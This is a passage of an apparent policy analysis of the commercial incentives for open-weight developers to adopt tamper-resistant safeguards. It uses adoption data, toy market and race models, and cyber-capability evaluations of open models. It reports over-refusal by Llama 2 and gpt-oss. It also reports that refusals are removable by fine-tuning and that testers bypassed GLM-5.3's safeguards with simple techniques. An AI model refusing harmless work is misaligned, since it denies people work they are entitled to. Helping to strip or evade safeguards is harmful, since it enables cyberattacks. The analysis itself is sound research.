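The episode supports the claim that users will reject a filtered model, but it is weak evidence of how many users a well-designed filter would drive away. Stability AI's filter made the model worse at an everyday task, came with an unpopular technical change, and broke compatibility with people's existing work. The alternative, version 1.5, was comparable for the purposes of this question. It was also free, familiar and already on users' computers, so no rival had to release one.

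### Llama 2's false refusals

The chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, refused far too many requests. They would turn down a question about how to kill a computer process, apparently because of the word "kill". Within weeks, Meta advised programmers to drop the default instructions that told the model to be cautious, because they were causing false refusals. When it released Llama 3 in April 2024, it advertised a much lower rate of false refusals as an improvement. Meta evidently thought the refusals were bad for its models, but it is hard to tell how many users it lost because of them. Lambert and Brand put Meta's share of new derivatives at 25% in November 2023, and Mistral's reached 57% a month later. Mistral's first model had very little safety training, but it also had a more permissive licence and beat larger Llama 2 models on standard tests. Programmers who liked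 Llama 2 could avoid its refusals anyway, because Meta had published the base models, which had no refusal training. Llama 2 was still widely downloaded. By May 2026, its base model with 7 billion parameters had 31.2 million downloads and its chat version with 13 billion had 15.5 million, which put both among the ten most downloaded models of their size in Lambert and Brand's list.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the strongest evidence that a developer can include safeguards that appear costly and still attract users. OpenAI released two versions in August 2025, with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. It reused filters from GPT-4o to remove some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from the training data, then trained the models to refuse harmful requests.

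After the launch, hobbyists complained that OpenAI's models refused harmless requests and used up their reasoning on whether a request broke the company's rules. They also found the models weak at fiction and general knowledge. Some of the poor results occurred because hosting companies had not yet set up the models' unusual conversation format correctly.

If these complaints deterred people, the effect did not last. gpt-oss-120b had 429,000 downloads in its first week and about 359,000 in its second, then gained 1.9 million over the next 16 days. At 180 days it had 21.5 million, 20.3 times the threshold for its size in Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric. By 23 May 2026, it had 37.8 million, compared with 6.1 million for the next most downloaded model in its class. The smaller gpt-oss-20b had 68.3 million, nearly twice as many as the second most downloaded model in a much more crowded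 class.

Automatic downloads could account for some of this, but people also paid to use the models. OpenAI's open models handled 1.65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in less than four months, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. That is about 0.42 trillion a month, almost the same as Qwen's average over the thirteen months to November 2025. The comparison is somewhat biased in OpenAI's favor, because open models' share of OpenRouter's traffic grew over the period.

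Several things other than safeguards made gpt-oss attractive. OpenAI was the best-known name in AI, and it had not released a major open-weight language model since 2019. The licence lets businesses use the models freely, which was more of an advantage over Llama and some of Mistral's large models than over Qwen, because many Qwen models also allow this. OpenAI also stored most of the weights in a compact 4-bit format, which lets the larger model run on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one on a good home computer.

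Two later models of almost the same size help to separate these explanations. The table gives their scores on the Relative Adoption Metric.

| Model | Developer | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days | Downloads at 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 19.2 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 6.5 million |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | 17.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 | 5.2 million |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Alibaba | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 3.2 million |

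NVIDIA's model did nearly as well as OpenAI's, although far fewer people know NVIDIA as a maker of language models, so the OpenAI brand was probably not essential to its model's success. Both American models did much better than Alibaba's, even though Alibaba leads in most other size classes. Lambert and Brand see this as a sign that American models are relatively popular at this size. Some businesses may want to avoid Chinese models for political reasons. SiliconANGLE notes that the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on a trade blacklist in 2025. But Alibaba's customers also had a good smaller option in Qwen3.5-35B, which had 12.7 million downloads after 60 days.

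A company that wanted a strong American open-weight model the size of gpt-oss-120b in late 2025 may have had no comparable alternative. The model was also close to the best open-weight model from any country when it appeared, and Interconnects placed it only slightly behind MiniMax M2. OpenAI could risk annoying some users because they would have had trouble finding a similar model elsewhere.

OpenAI's two open-weight models seem to have been less popular with people who fine-tune models than their download counts would suggest. At the end of 2025, they had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models or all of Mistral's. But Interconnects found that fine-tuned models were concentrated among those based on five developers' models, and OpenAI was not one of the five.

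Neither Interconnects nor Lambert and Brand give a separate derivative count for gpt-oss, but Lambert and Brand's regional figures set a rough upper limit on its share. In February 2026, Chinese models had 70% of new derivatives and European models had 4%, which leaves 26% for American models. Meta had 11% and Google about 10%, so OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft, IBM and all other American developers together had around 5%.

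Size cannot be the whole reason few people fine-tuned gpt-oss, because gpt-oss-20b is small enough for many people to fine-tune and was the most downloaded model in its class. OpenAI did not publish base models, the 4-bit format made fine-tuning more awkward at first, and people who fine-tune already had recipes and tools for Qwen. The refusals may also have put some of them off, but there is no way to tell how many. gpt-oss shows that a model can become extremely popular with people who run it as it is while attracting few who want to modify it. A developer whose safeguards made a model harder to fine-tune could miss the loss of those users if it watched only the download count.

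gpt-oss is less informative about strong tamper resistance, because modified copies without its refusals appeared soon after the release. People who disliked the refusals did not have to choose another developer's model.

### Which costs users punish

Users seem most likely to leave when a safeguard interferes with something they do often and another available model does it without trouble. Stable Diffusion 2.0 met both conditions. Users of gpt-oss encountered refusals too, but many apparently saw few in their ordinary work, or could find no equally capable model that ran on their hardware. The filtering of dangerous chemistry and biology does not seem to have been a major complaint, as one would expect if hardly anyone needed the missing knowledge.

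A narrow filter on virology should therefore drive away few ordinary users if it leaves medicine and general biology mostly intact. TAR, the method that trains a finished model against simulated attacks, would be much riskier. A model that loses nearly half its score on a hard general exam will do worse at programming and many other common tasks, and people who use hosted models can compare it with a rival in minutes. The risk from refusals is somewhere in between and depends mainly on how often the model refuses harmless requests.

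Companies with a fine-tuned product are unlikely to abandon it because of a safeguard in the developer's next model, since they can keep using the weights they have. The developer would lose them later, when they start a new project or decide whether to upgrade, and this could take a year or more to show up in the figures. Slow switching gives a developer little protection when it adds a safeguard to a new release, because existing users stay on the old release, which does not have the safeguard.

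## When adopting a costly safeguard alone defeats the developer

A toy market shows when adopting a safeguard alone is commercially self-defeating and how much that depends on what rivals do. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured how strongly users of open-weight models react to a tamper-resistance tax.

### Three equal developers

Three developers share a market worth 100 points. Their models are equally good, so each developer starts with a third. Adopting the safeguard imposes a tax *t* on users and multiplies the model's attractiveness by exp(−*kt*), where *k* is users' sensitivity to the tax. Each developer's share is its own model's attractiveness divided by the total for all three. If only one developer adopts, its share is

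100 · exp(−*kt*) / (exp(−*kt*) + 2).

The 2 stands for the two rivals, whose models each have an attractiveness of 1.

Only the product *kt* matters, so a large tax has the same effect as a small one if users are proportionally less sensitive to it. With *kt* = 0.1, the lone adopter's share falls by 2.2 points to 31.1%. With *kt* = 1, it falls by 17.8 points to 15.5%, less than half its original level. If the other two developers also adopt the safeguard, all three models are equally worse and each developer's share returns to a third. But a developer that then drops the safeguard alone gains 2.3 points in the first case and 24.3 in the second.

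On a chess-style rating, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so *kt* = 0.1 corresponds to a drop of about 17 points and *kt* = 1 to about 174. Pasch's data on refusals implied a drop of about six points for a model that refuses 2.7% of requests and 24 for one that refuses 10%. If people chose models the way Arena's voters choose answers, a developer whose model alone refused at those rates would lose 0.8 and 3.0 percentage points of market share, respectively. But many people may simply take whichever model ranks first, in which case *k* is much larger.

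Now let *b* be what the developer itself gains from adopting, measured in the same points. It might get a better reputation, lower liability or some customers who want a hardened model. Adopting alone pays only if

*b* > 200 · (1 − exp(−*kt*)) / (3 · (2 + exp(−*kt*))).

The right-hand side is the loss described above, 2.2 or 17.8 points. It never exceeds 33.3 points, however large the tax, because a developer cannot lose more points than it has.

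The cost of adopting also depends on how many rivals have adopted already.

| Rivals with the safeguard | Cost of adopting, *kt* = 0.1 | Cost of adopting, *kt* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 17.8 |
| One | 2.22 | 21.0 |
| Both | 2.26 | 24.3 |

An unhardened model stands out more when its rivals carry the tax, so a developer gives up more by hardening it. With *kt* = 1, nobody adopts if *b* is below 17.8, and everyone adopts if it is above 24.3. Between those values, one developer adopts if *b* is below 21.0 and two adopt if it is above, even though all three are identical. With *kt* = 0.1, this middle range is too narrow to matter, and everyone adopts once *b* passes about 2.3 points.

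### When it is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all of them would be better off if they all cooperated. The toy market fits this description when *b* is above zero but below the market share a developer loses by adopting alone. If *kt* is 1 and *b* is 10, a lone adopter falls from 33.3 points to 25.5 (15.5 of market share plus the benefit), so nobody adopts. If all three adopted, each would have 43.3.

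Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, analysed choices like this for any number of people. Hockey players went without helmets partly because they thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, though one said that most of them would happily follow a league rule. Schelling asks how many people have to cooperate before the cooperators are better off than if nobody had. In the toy market with *kt* = 1, two developers are enough if *b* is at least 12.1. With *b* at 15, those two would have 36.2 points each, while the third would have 57.6 without adopting the safeguard. Either of the two could still get 42.2 by dropping it, so they would need some way to enforce the arrangement.

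The comparison with helmets also suggests why *b* may be small. A helmet protects the player who wears it, whereas a tamper-resistant model mostly protects strangers from other people's misuse. If *b* is zero, the developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Each has a third of the market whether all or none adopt, so they have no common interest in an agreement, even if one would make the public far safer. Schelling treats a fixed total like this as a limiting case. A benefit that all developers share would restore the dilemma. Avoiding a scandal that damages trust in open models might be such a benefit, since a developer could gain from it without adopting the safeguard.

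Developers could lose from an agreement if users can leave all three. Suppose last year's weights, which have no safeguard, are as attractive as a new model without the tax. Each developer then starts with 25 points. With *kt* = 1, universal adoption cuts that to 17.5, so an agreement is worthwhile only if *b* exceeds 7.5, while adopting alone requires *b* to exceed 14.1. This scenario seems realistic for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw the old releases.

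### Feedback and two stable outcomes

In the feedback loop, a model's popularity brings it more users. A simple way to add this loop is to multiply each model's attractiveness by its market share raised to the power *r*. A higher *r* means a stronger loop. *Pricing under a multinomial logit model with non linear network effects* (2020) proves that, in a closely related market, shares settle into a single equilibrium when *r* is between 0 and 1.

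In the toy market, a loop of that strength has the same effect as replacing *kt* with *kt*/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, the loss from adopting alone rises from 2.2 to 4.3 points with the small tax, and from 17.8 to 27.0 points with the large one. The loop does not, however, create a second stable outcome.

When *r* is above 1, small advantages grow until one developer has the whole market, and the starting shares determine which one. With *r* = 1.5 and *kt* = 0.1, a developer with a hardened model still takes over if it starts with more than 1.22 times the share of each rival. With *kt* = 1, it needs 7.4 times. If it starts below the threshold, its share falls to zero. The same safeguard could therefore be harmless to a dominant developer but drive one with a slightly smaller lead out of the market. However, Mistral and Meta both lost large leads in derivatives, so the real feedback loop is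 probably weaker than this.

A different feedback loop could make developers' adoption choices reinforce each other. Suppose tools and recipes written for one hardened model work on all hardened models, and those written for one ordinary model work on all ordinary models. Each rival who makes the same choice as a developer then multiplies the attractiveness of that developer's model by exp(*f*). A lone adopter loses as much as if the tax term were *kt* + *f*, because it also gives up the tools its rivals share. A developer who alone drops the safeguard gains only as much as if the term were *kt* − *f*.

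With *kt* = 1 and *f* = 0.5, a developer that adopts the safeguard alone loses 23.3 points, while one that drops it alone gains 11.9. If *b* is 15, no developer wants to adopt first, but once all three have adopted, none wants to stop, so both no adoption and universal adoption are stable. With *kt* = 0.1, universal adoption is stable even if *b* is zero, because a developer that dropped the safeguard would lose 8.2 points. A developer that adopted alone would still lose 11.8 points, more than five times what it would lose from the tax without the loop.

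Schelling points out that a situation with two stable outcomes is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because people only have to switch together and nobody wants to switch back afterwards. Open-weight developers probably aren't in this position. Methods such as SEAM and TAR interfere with fine-tuning in different ways, so a recipe that works on one hardened model may not work on another. Filtered models can be fine-tuned without special tools. Unless developers settled on one method, *f* would be close to zero.

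Two stable outcomes can also arise if an unsafe developer risks its own profits. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes two developers who each choose to be always safe or always unsafe.

Two safe developers earn 59 each. If only one is safe, it earns 5.4, while the unsafe one earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster. Two unsafe developers earn 68 each if they avoid disaster. When the risk of disaster is below 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Above 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe, and between those thresholds either outcome is stable. Safety is stable only at such high risk because an unsafe developer earns so much when the other is safe. A company would normally keep its revenue if someone misused its open weights, so its own risk of losing its earnings is presumably far lower than 51.5%.

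### Leaders, niches and developers who don't need the share

Real developers are not equal. Suppose one developer's model has a lead worth 1.5 in the same units as *kt*, which gives it 69.1 points at the start. A safeguard with *kt* = 1 uses up two-thirds of that lead. The developer drops to 45.2 points, still well ahead of both rivals. It loses about 24 points, compared with 17.8 for an equal developer, but a smaller proportion of its users (35% instead of 53%).

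If everyone instead picks the single best model, the leader keeps all its users until the safeguard lowers its model's quality by more than its lead, and then it loses them all. Actual users are somewhere between these extremes, so a lead protects a developer's rank more reliably than its market share. Keeping its rank may be enough for a company that releases models to impress potential recruits, but is less likely to be enough for one that sells hosting.

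Training on more data may not make up for the performance a leader loses to a safeguard. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a new one that each decide how much of their training data to label for performance and how much for safety. The established company has to meet a stricter safety standard to avoid damage to its reputation. The paper proves that the new company can match the established company's performance with a finite amount of data, even if the established company has an unlimited amount. The proof is for linear regression, a much simpler technique than a language model, and it assumes that safety and performance pull in different directions. That assumption may fit TAR, which lowered general exam scores, better than it fits a filter on dangerous biology.

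Such a filter also affects users very unevenly. Suppose that 5% of users need the restricted subject and face *kt* = 3, while the rest notice nothing. The lone adopter loses 1.5 points of market share. Applying the average tax, *kt* = 0.15, to every user would give a loss of 3.2 points, more than twice as much. Even if the filtered model were useless to that 5%, the developer could lose only its one-third share of those users, or 1.7 points. A narrow safeguard can therefore make the model much worse for some users without doing much harm to the developer, unless those users are unusually valuable to it.

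Some buyers may prefer a hardened model. If a tenth of the market insisted on one, a lone adopter would win that whole tenth and gain 6.7 percentage points of market share. It would lose 2.0 points among other buyers if *kt* = 0.1, or 16.0 if *kt* = 1, so adopting alone would increase its share only in the first case. To break even, a developer needs buyers who insist on a hardened model to make up about 3% of the market when *kt* = 0.1 and 21% when *kt* = 1.

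This kind of benefit disappears as rivals adopt the safeguard too. With the small tax and a tenth of buyers insisting on a hardened model, competition leads all three developers to adopt. They divide those buyers equally and end up with the shares they started with. A developer who then dropped the safeguard would lose 3.3 points of market share among the insistent buyers and gain only 2.0 among the others.

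Developers also differ in how much they value market share. If a developer values a point of share at a tenth of what its rivals do, it will adopt the safeguard alone with *kt* = 1 once *b* exceeds 1.8 points instead of 17.8. The non-profit Ai2 may be in roughly this position. Measuring *b* and the losses in money would be better, because points of share count every user equally, but the necessary figures are not public.

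### Theories of racing

Most formal work on competition and AI safety concerns a race for one prize. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume several teams are trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

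If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, then with *n* teams each chooses

*s* = μ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

When μ and the enmity *e* both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 67% for three. Halving *e* lowers the three-team figure to 33%. If capabilities are public, the leading team's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a large enough lead can be completely safe. But leads are often small, and for three teams with μ and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 75%. Open-weight developers can run each other's models and read the same leaderboards, so the case with public capabilities is closer to their situation.

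The race is harsher than the toy market because the runner-up gets no prize of its own. Adding rivals also matters more in the race. In the toy market with *kt* = 1, going from three developers to ten raises the share of users a lone adopter loses only from 53% to 61%. But the race is gentler in that a disaster wipes out the winner's prize, so every team has some private reason to be careful, whereas an open-weight developer may have hardly any.

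*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) has a model closer to the toy market. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by everyone's total, the same formula as for market share above. The model also includes a "safety tax", which means that better performance can make safety harder to achieve. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for chosen settings instead of proving general results.

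In these calculations, giving one developer sufficiently cheap computing makes a disaster very unlikely, because that developer can stay far ahead and still spend heavily on safety. Smaller advantages can raise the risk, including when they go to a developer only slightly more cautious than its rivals. This supports the idea that a clear leader can afford a safeguard that a mid-ranked developer cannot. As in the older race model, though, spending on safety is worthwhile because a disaster hurts every developer.

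Shared danger can lead rivals to slow down even without an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced, profit-maximizing firms both pause while their capabilities are only modestly ahead of safety research, but race once the gap is large. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, harm that a firm ignores because it falls on others, and the contest itself. The toy market includes only the contest. The results about shared danger would be more relevant if developers of open-weight models thought one serious misuse could lead governments to ban all such models.

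### Trust and the chance that rivals follow

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) use a simpler framework in which two companies each choose to cooperate or defect. A company cooperates if it expects a higher payoff from doing so, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. They derive five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust that the other will cooperate, a large gain when both do, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting the other's cooperation, and a large loss when both defect. They argue from these incentives that AI companies may face this cooperation problem, but they don't prove that any particular market does.

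Most of these conditions carry over to open-weight developers. The one about trust does not always. Suppose that *kt* is 1 and a developer believes that its two rivals will both adopt with probability *p*, and that otherwise neither will. Adopting pays if

*b* > 17.8 + 6.5*p*.

The more the developer trusts its rivals, the larger the benefit it needs, because an unhardened model would win more users from two hardened ones. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that trust can backfire this way when each player wants to do the opposite of the other. With the shared tools from earlier and *f* = 0.5, the condition becomes *b* > 23.3 − 11.4*p*, so more trust lowers the benefit needed. Public promises to adopt a safeguard could therefore encourage rivals to follow or to hold out, depending on whether hardened models make each other more useful.

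Askell and colleagues also observe that cooperation is easier when companies interact repeatedly, since each can punish the other later. Open-weight developers release new models often enough for this to work. They can also check each other's safeguards better than closed developers can, because anyone with the weights can attack a safeguard and see how long it lasts. But a developer that retaliates by dropping its own safeguard adds an unhardened model to the hardened ones already in circulation, so punishing a rival may permanently increase what misusers can get.

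### Theories of the supply chain

Race models leave out the companies that adapt someone else's model. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) focuses on them. A developer and a specialist first agree on how to share the revenue. The developer then brings a general model to some level of performance. Depending on its costs and its share of the revenue, the specialist improves the model for a particular use, uses it as it is, or doesn't use it.

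A fine-tunability tax can reduce the developer's profit even if the specialist keeps using its model. Suppose revenue equals final performance, the two sides split it evenly, and each side's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. The developer raises performance to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. If a safeguard doubles the specialist's costs, the specialist raises performance only to 0.375. Its profit falls by a sixth, to 0.156, and the developer's falls by a third, to 0.125.

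The specialist stays because it would earn nothing otherwise. Laufer and colleagues include no rival developer and normally set the payoff from walking away to zero. If a rival offered the same deal without the safeguard, the specialist could earn 0.1875 there and would leave. Their results therefore cover the damage a tax does within a partnership but not the threat of losing the partner. They also suggest that a specialist whose fine-tuning costs rise may use the model unmodified, which is less visible than leaving.

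In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a company adapts one developer's model in the first period and may switch to a rival newcomer's in the second. The company's experience makes the first model cheaper to adapt again but helps less with the newcomer's. When this learning effect is strong enough, the first developer charges a low fee early on to encourage adaptation and keep the customer later.

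The developer chooses its fee and how open to be, but not whether to add a safeguard. The mechanism still suggests that timing matters, because a fine-tunability tax in the first period would discourage the adaptation that later keeps customers. A new developer trying to build a customer base therefore has more to lose from the tax than an established one. The established developer is less protected if customers' experience carries over to other models, which Xu and colleagues find makes customers harder to retain. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) also treats openness as a competitive choice, so a developer facing a costly safeguard might publish less of its model instead of accepting the tax.

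Other supply-chain models are relevant to *b*. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a company that hosts a model for several competing businesses. Safety training reduces embarrassing accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The businesses benefit and pay the company for access, but their fees don't fully reflect that benefit, so the company may invest too little in safety training. This can happen even though safety training never makes the product less useful in Tsoy's analysis, which corresponds to *kt* = 0.

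An open-weight developer usually collects no fee from someone running a downloaded copy, so it presumably captures even less of the benefit. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, whose victims may not be customers of anyone in the chain. Both points help explain the limited private incentives Casper and colleagues describe. Buyers who cannot tell whether a safeguard works also have little reason to pay for it, a problem Askell and colleagues describe for AI safety in general.

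A developer may also leave safety to the companies downstream. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak safety requirement on these downstream specialists alone can make the final product less safe, because the developer then relies on them to meet it. This division of labour cannot provide tamper resistance when the person modifying the model intends to misuse it.

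None of these models includes competing open-weight developers, only some of whom adopt a safeguard. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) comes close in subject because it compares open releases that have default safeguards with those that have minimal restrictions. But it evaluates a single laboratory's choices from society's point of view and leaves strategic competition between actors to future work.

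## Whether one developer's safeguard reduces misuse while rivals release without it

Someone who wants an AI model's help with a cyberattack needs only one model that will give it. If a model with a safeguard and a model without one are equally good at the task and equally easy to get, that person can download the model without the safeguard, so the safeguard does not prevent the misuse.

For the same reason, only so much tamper resistance is worth adding. A safeguard that withstands 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning is no better than one that withstands 100 if the misuser would find it easier to download another model than to try to remove either safeguard.

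In practice, a lone safeguard might prevent some of the harm. Suppose it cannot be removed, and consider only the people who would otherwise have misused the adopter's model. If a share *s* of them switch to an unprotected rival, and the rival is *q* times as likely to get them what they want, the safeguard prevents a fraction

1 − *s* · *q*

of the harm they would have done. When *s* and *q* are both 1, it prevents nothing. If 80% of them switch to a model that succeeds 70% as often, it prevents 44%. There is reasonable evidence about *q*, at least for cyberattacks, and very little about *s*.

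### The unprotected models on offer

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is an obvious substitute for a hardened model. The non-profit SaferAI gave it offensive-cyber tasks and biology tasks with both harmful and legitimate uses. It refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In both fields, it was a few months behind two leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish testing its cyber abilities.

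The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result than SaferAI, whose tasks GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious purpose, but none of ten longer tasks that required it to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when a request isn't overtly malicious. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. Someone running their own copy can remove the refusals, so it matters little to them which requests the model refuses by default.

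*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

The lower end of the estimate comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The upper end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also warns against applying the estimate to other subjects, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

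Safeguards and cost barely hindered AISI when it tested the open models. One attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but outside testers also found the model unusually capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's strongest result for an openly available model.

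### What a leader's safeguard could buy

AISI's estimate shows roughly how long a closed developer can keep a new ability out of general circulation. For an open-weight developer acting alone, that period depends on the next-best open model, which is usually closer behind.

Suppose Z.ai had somehow made GLM-5.2 useless for hacking and impossible to tamper with. CAISI thinks it was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, so misusers would have had to use a weaker model, such as V4-Pro. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% and V4-Pro an estimated 32%. If all the misusers had switched to V4-Pro, and the puzzles were a fair guide to success at real attacks, *q* would have been 0.81 and the safeguard would have prevented about a fifth of the harm.

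Puzzles may understate the leader's advantage, because a long attack can fail at any step. A model with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps finishes the whole attack 19% of the time. With a 90% chance per step, it finishes 3% of the time. Attackers can often retry a failed step, so the real difference is probably smaller, but *q* could still be well below an estimate based on the models' test scores.

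Moonshot had announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July, about six weeks after GLM-5.2 came out. If Kimi K3 was at least as good at hacking, hardening GLM-5.2 would have delayed attackers' access to a model that capable by only about six weeks.

How much a six-week delay helps defenders depends on what they can do in that time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, and Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview gives some idea of how useful that time can be. The company first gave the model only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Hardening an open model would not help defenders in the same way unless the developer also gave them an unrestricted version, because hardening withholds the ability from them too. Six weeks would probably help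 less in biology, because developing a vaccine takes longer than patching a program.

### Misusers who do not switch

A skilled attacker would presumably compare several models and use the best one available, but casual misusers may just try whatever model they already have. If that model refused to help or lacked the knowledge, some would give up. Nobody seems to have measured how many, and a survey is unlikely to get answers from misusers.

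But familiarity can also work against a new safeguard, because the most familiar substitute for a hardened Qwen model would probably be an earlier Qwen model without the safeguard, which Alibaba could not withdraw. The safeguard would therefore reduce misuse more as the older models became outdated, unless a rival's model had replaced them by then.

Hardware also limits the choice of substitutes. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. Running it privately would require expensive equipment, and using a hosted copy would give the hosting company a chance to notice the misuse. GLM-5.3 would therefore not fully replace a laptop-sized model that had been hardened against misuse, but many small open-weight models without tamper resistance are already available.

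A popular model's safeguard could also spread through its derivatives. Most new derivatives start from Qwen models, so if Alibaba adopted a safeguard that survived ordinary fine-tuning, most new derivatives could end up with it. Some of these would run inside commercial products, whose customers cannot choose the weights. A customer who tried to misuse such a product would have to find another product or learn to run a model.

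Pretraining data filtering seems the safeguard best suited to being inherited by derivative models, since a derivative also lacks the filtered knowledge unless someone adds it. Developers can add it by accident. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned Qwen models on R1's output to make them reason like R1. If Qwen's pretraining data had been filtered and R1's had not, this could have restored some of the missing knowledge. Inheritance also doesn't stop a determined misuser, who can pick a model from another family.

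### Whether rivals follow or take advantage

The calculation so far assumes that rivals keep releasing models without the safeguard, but one successful release with it might change that. Developers don't know how data filtering would affect a leading model, because the published experiments used small ones. If a filtered model ranked near the top and attracted many users, rivals would have less reason to fear that filtering would make their own models less capable or less popular. If they then adopted it, the first developer would have helped reduce misuse of their models as well as its own, an effect that 1 − *s* · *q* leaves out.

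No open-weight release has tested whether one developer's safeguard reduces misuse while rivals release without it, but Z.ai has become more cautious. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. In August 2026, it said it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register to use their models most capable of exploiting flaws.

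The delay shows that competition does not rule out all restraint. But Z.ai said it delayed because of the model's own abilities, so the delay is not evidence that it followed a rival's example. The resulting safeguards were also weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models.

Rivals may instead use a developer's safeguards to market against it. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) thinks Z.ai hurried out GLM-5.2 on a Saturday to exploit anger at Anthropic, whose new model had undisclosed safeguards that affected AI researchers. Lambert also thinks Chinese open-weight developers have taken every such chance for an easy marketing win. People objected partly to the secrecy, so an openly documented filter on virology might not provoke the same reaction.

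### When the tax sends users to weaker safeguards

If a safeguard's drawbacks drive ordinary users to a rival's model, some casual misusers will leave too, and the safeguard will protect against fewer people. It can even increase misuse, but only if the rival's model is less protected than the developer's own model would have been without the new safeguard.

Suppose the adopter's ordinary refusals stop 3 of every 10 casual attempts at misuse, the hardened model stops 8, and the rival's model stops 1. If a fraction *f* of users leave, and casual misusers leave at the same rate as everyone else, the number stopped is

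8 · (1 − *f*) + 1 · *f* = 8 − 7*f*.

If the hardened model stops 8 misuse attempts where the original stopped 3, the safeguard reduces misuse as long as fewer than 71% of users leave for a rival's model. If it stops only 4, the safeguard increases misuse once more than a third leave.

In the toy model of a market with three equal developers, a developer that adopted a safeguard alone lost about 7% of its users with the small tax and 53% with the large one. In this example, the large tax would therefore be tolerable for the strong safeguard but harmful for the weak one. The worst choice is a safeguard that noticeably damages a model but gives little protection, which fairly describes TAR's refusal version. A narrow biology filter is much less likely to backfire, because few users would leave over it.

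These numbers are invented, but Hugging Face did move in this direction when it switched to GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE. The switch had a legitimate purpose and did no harm. Still, a company that keeps using such a model for other work may expose its customers to weaker safeguards.

### Competitor clauses in safety policies

The large AI companies publish policies on when a model is too dangerous to release or needs stronger protection. Several of these policies now depend partly on what competitors do.

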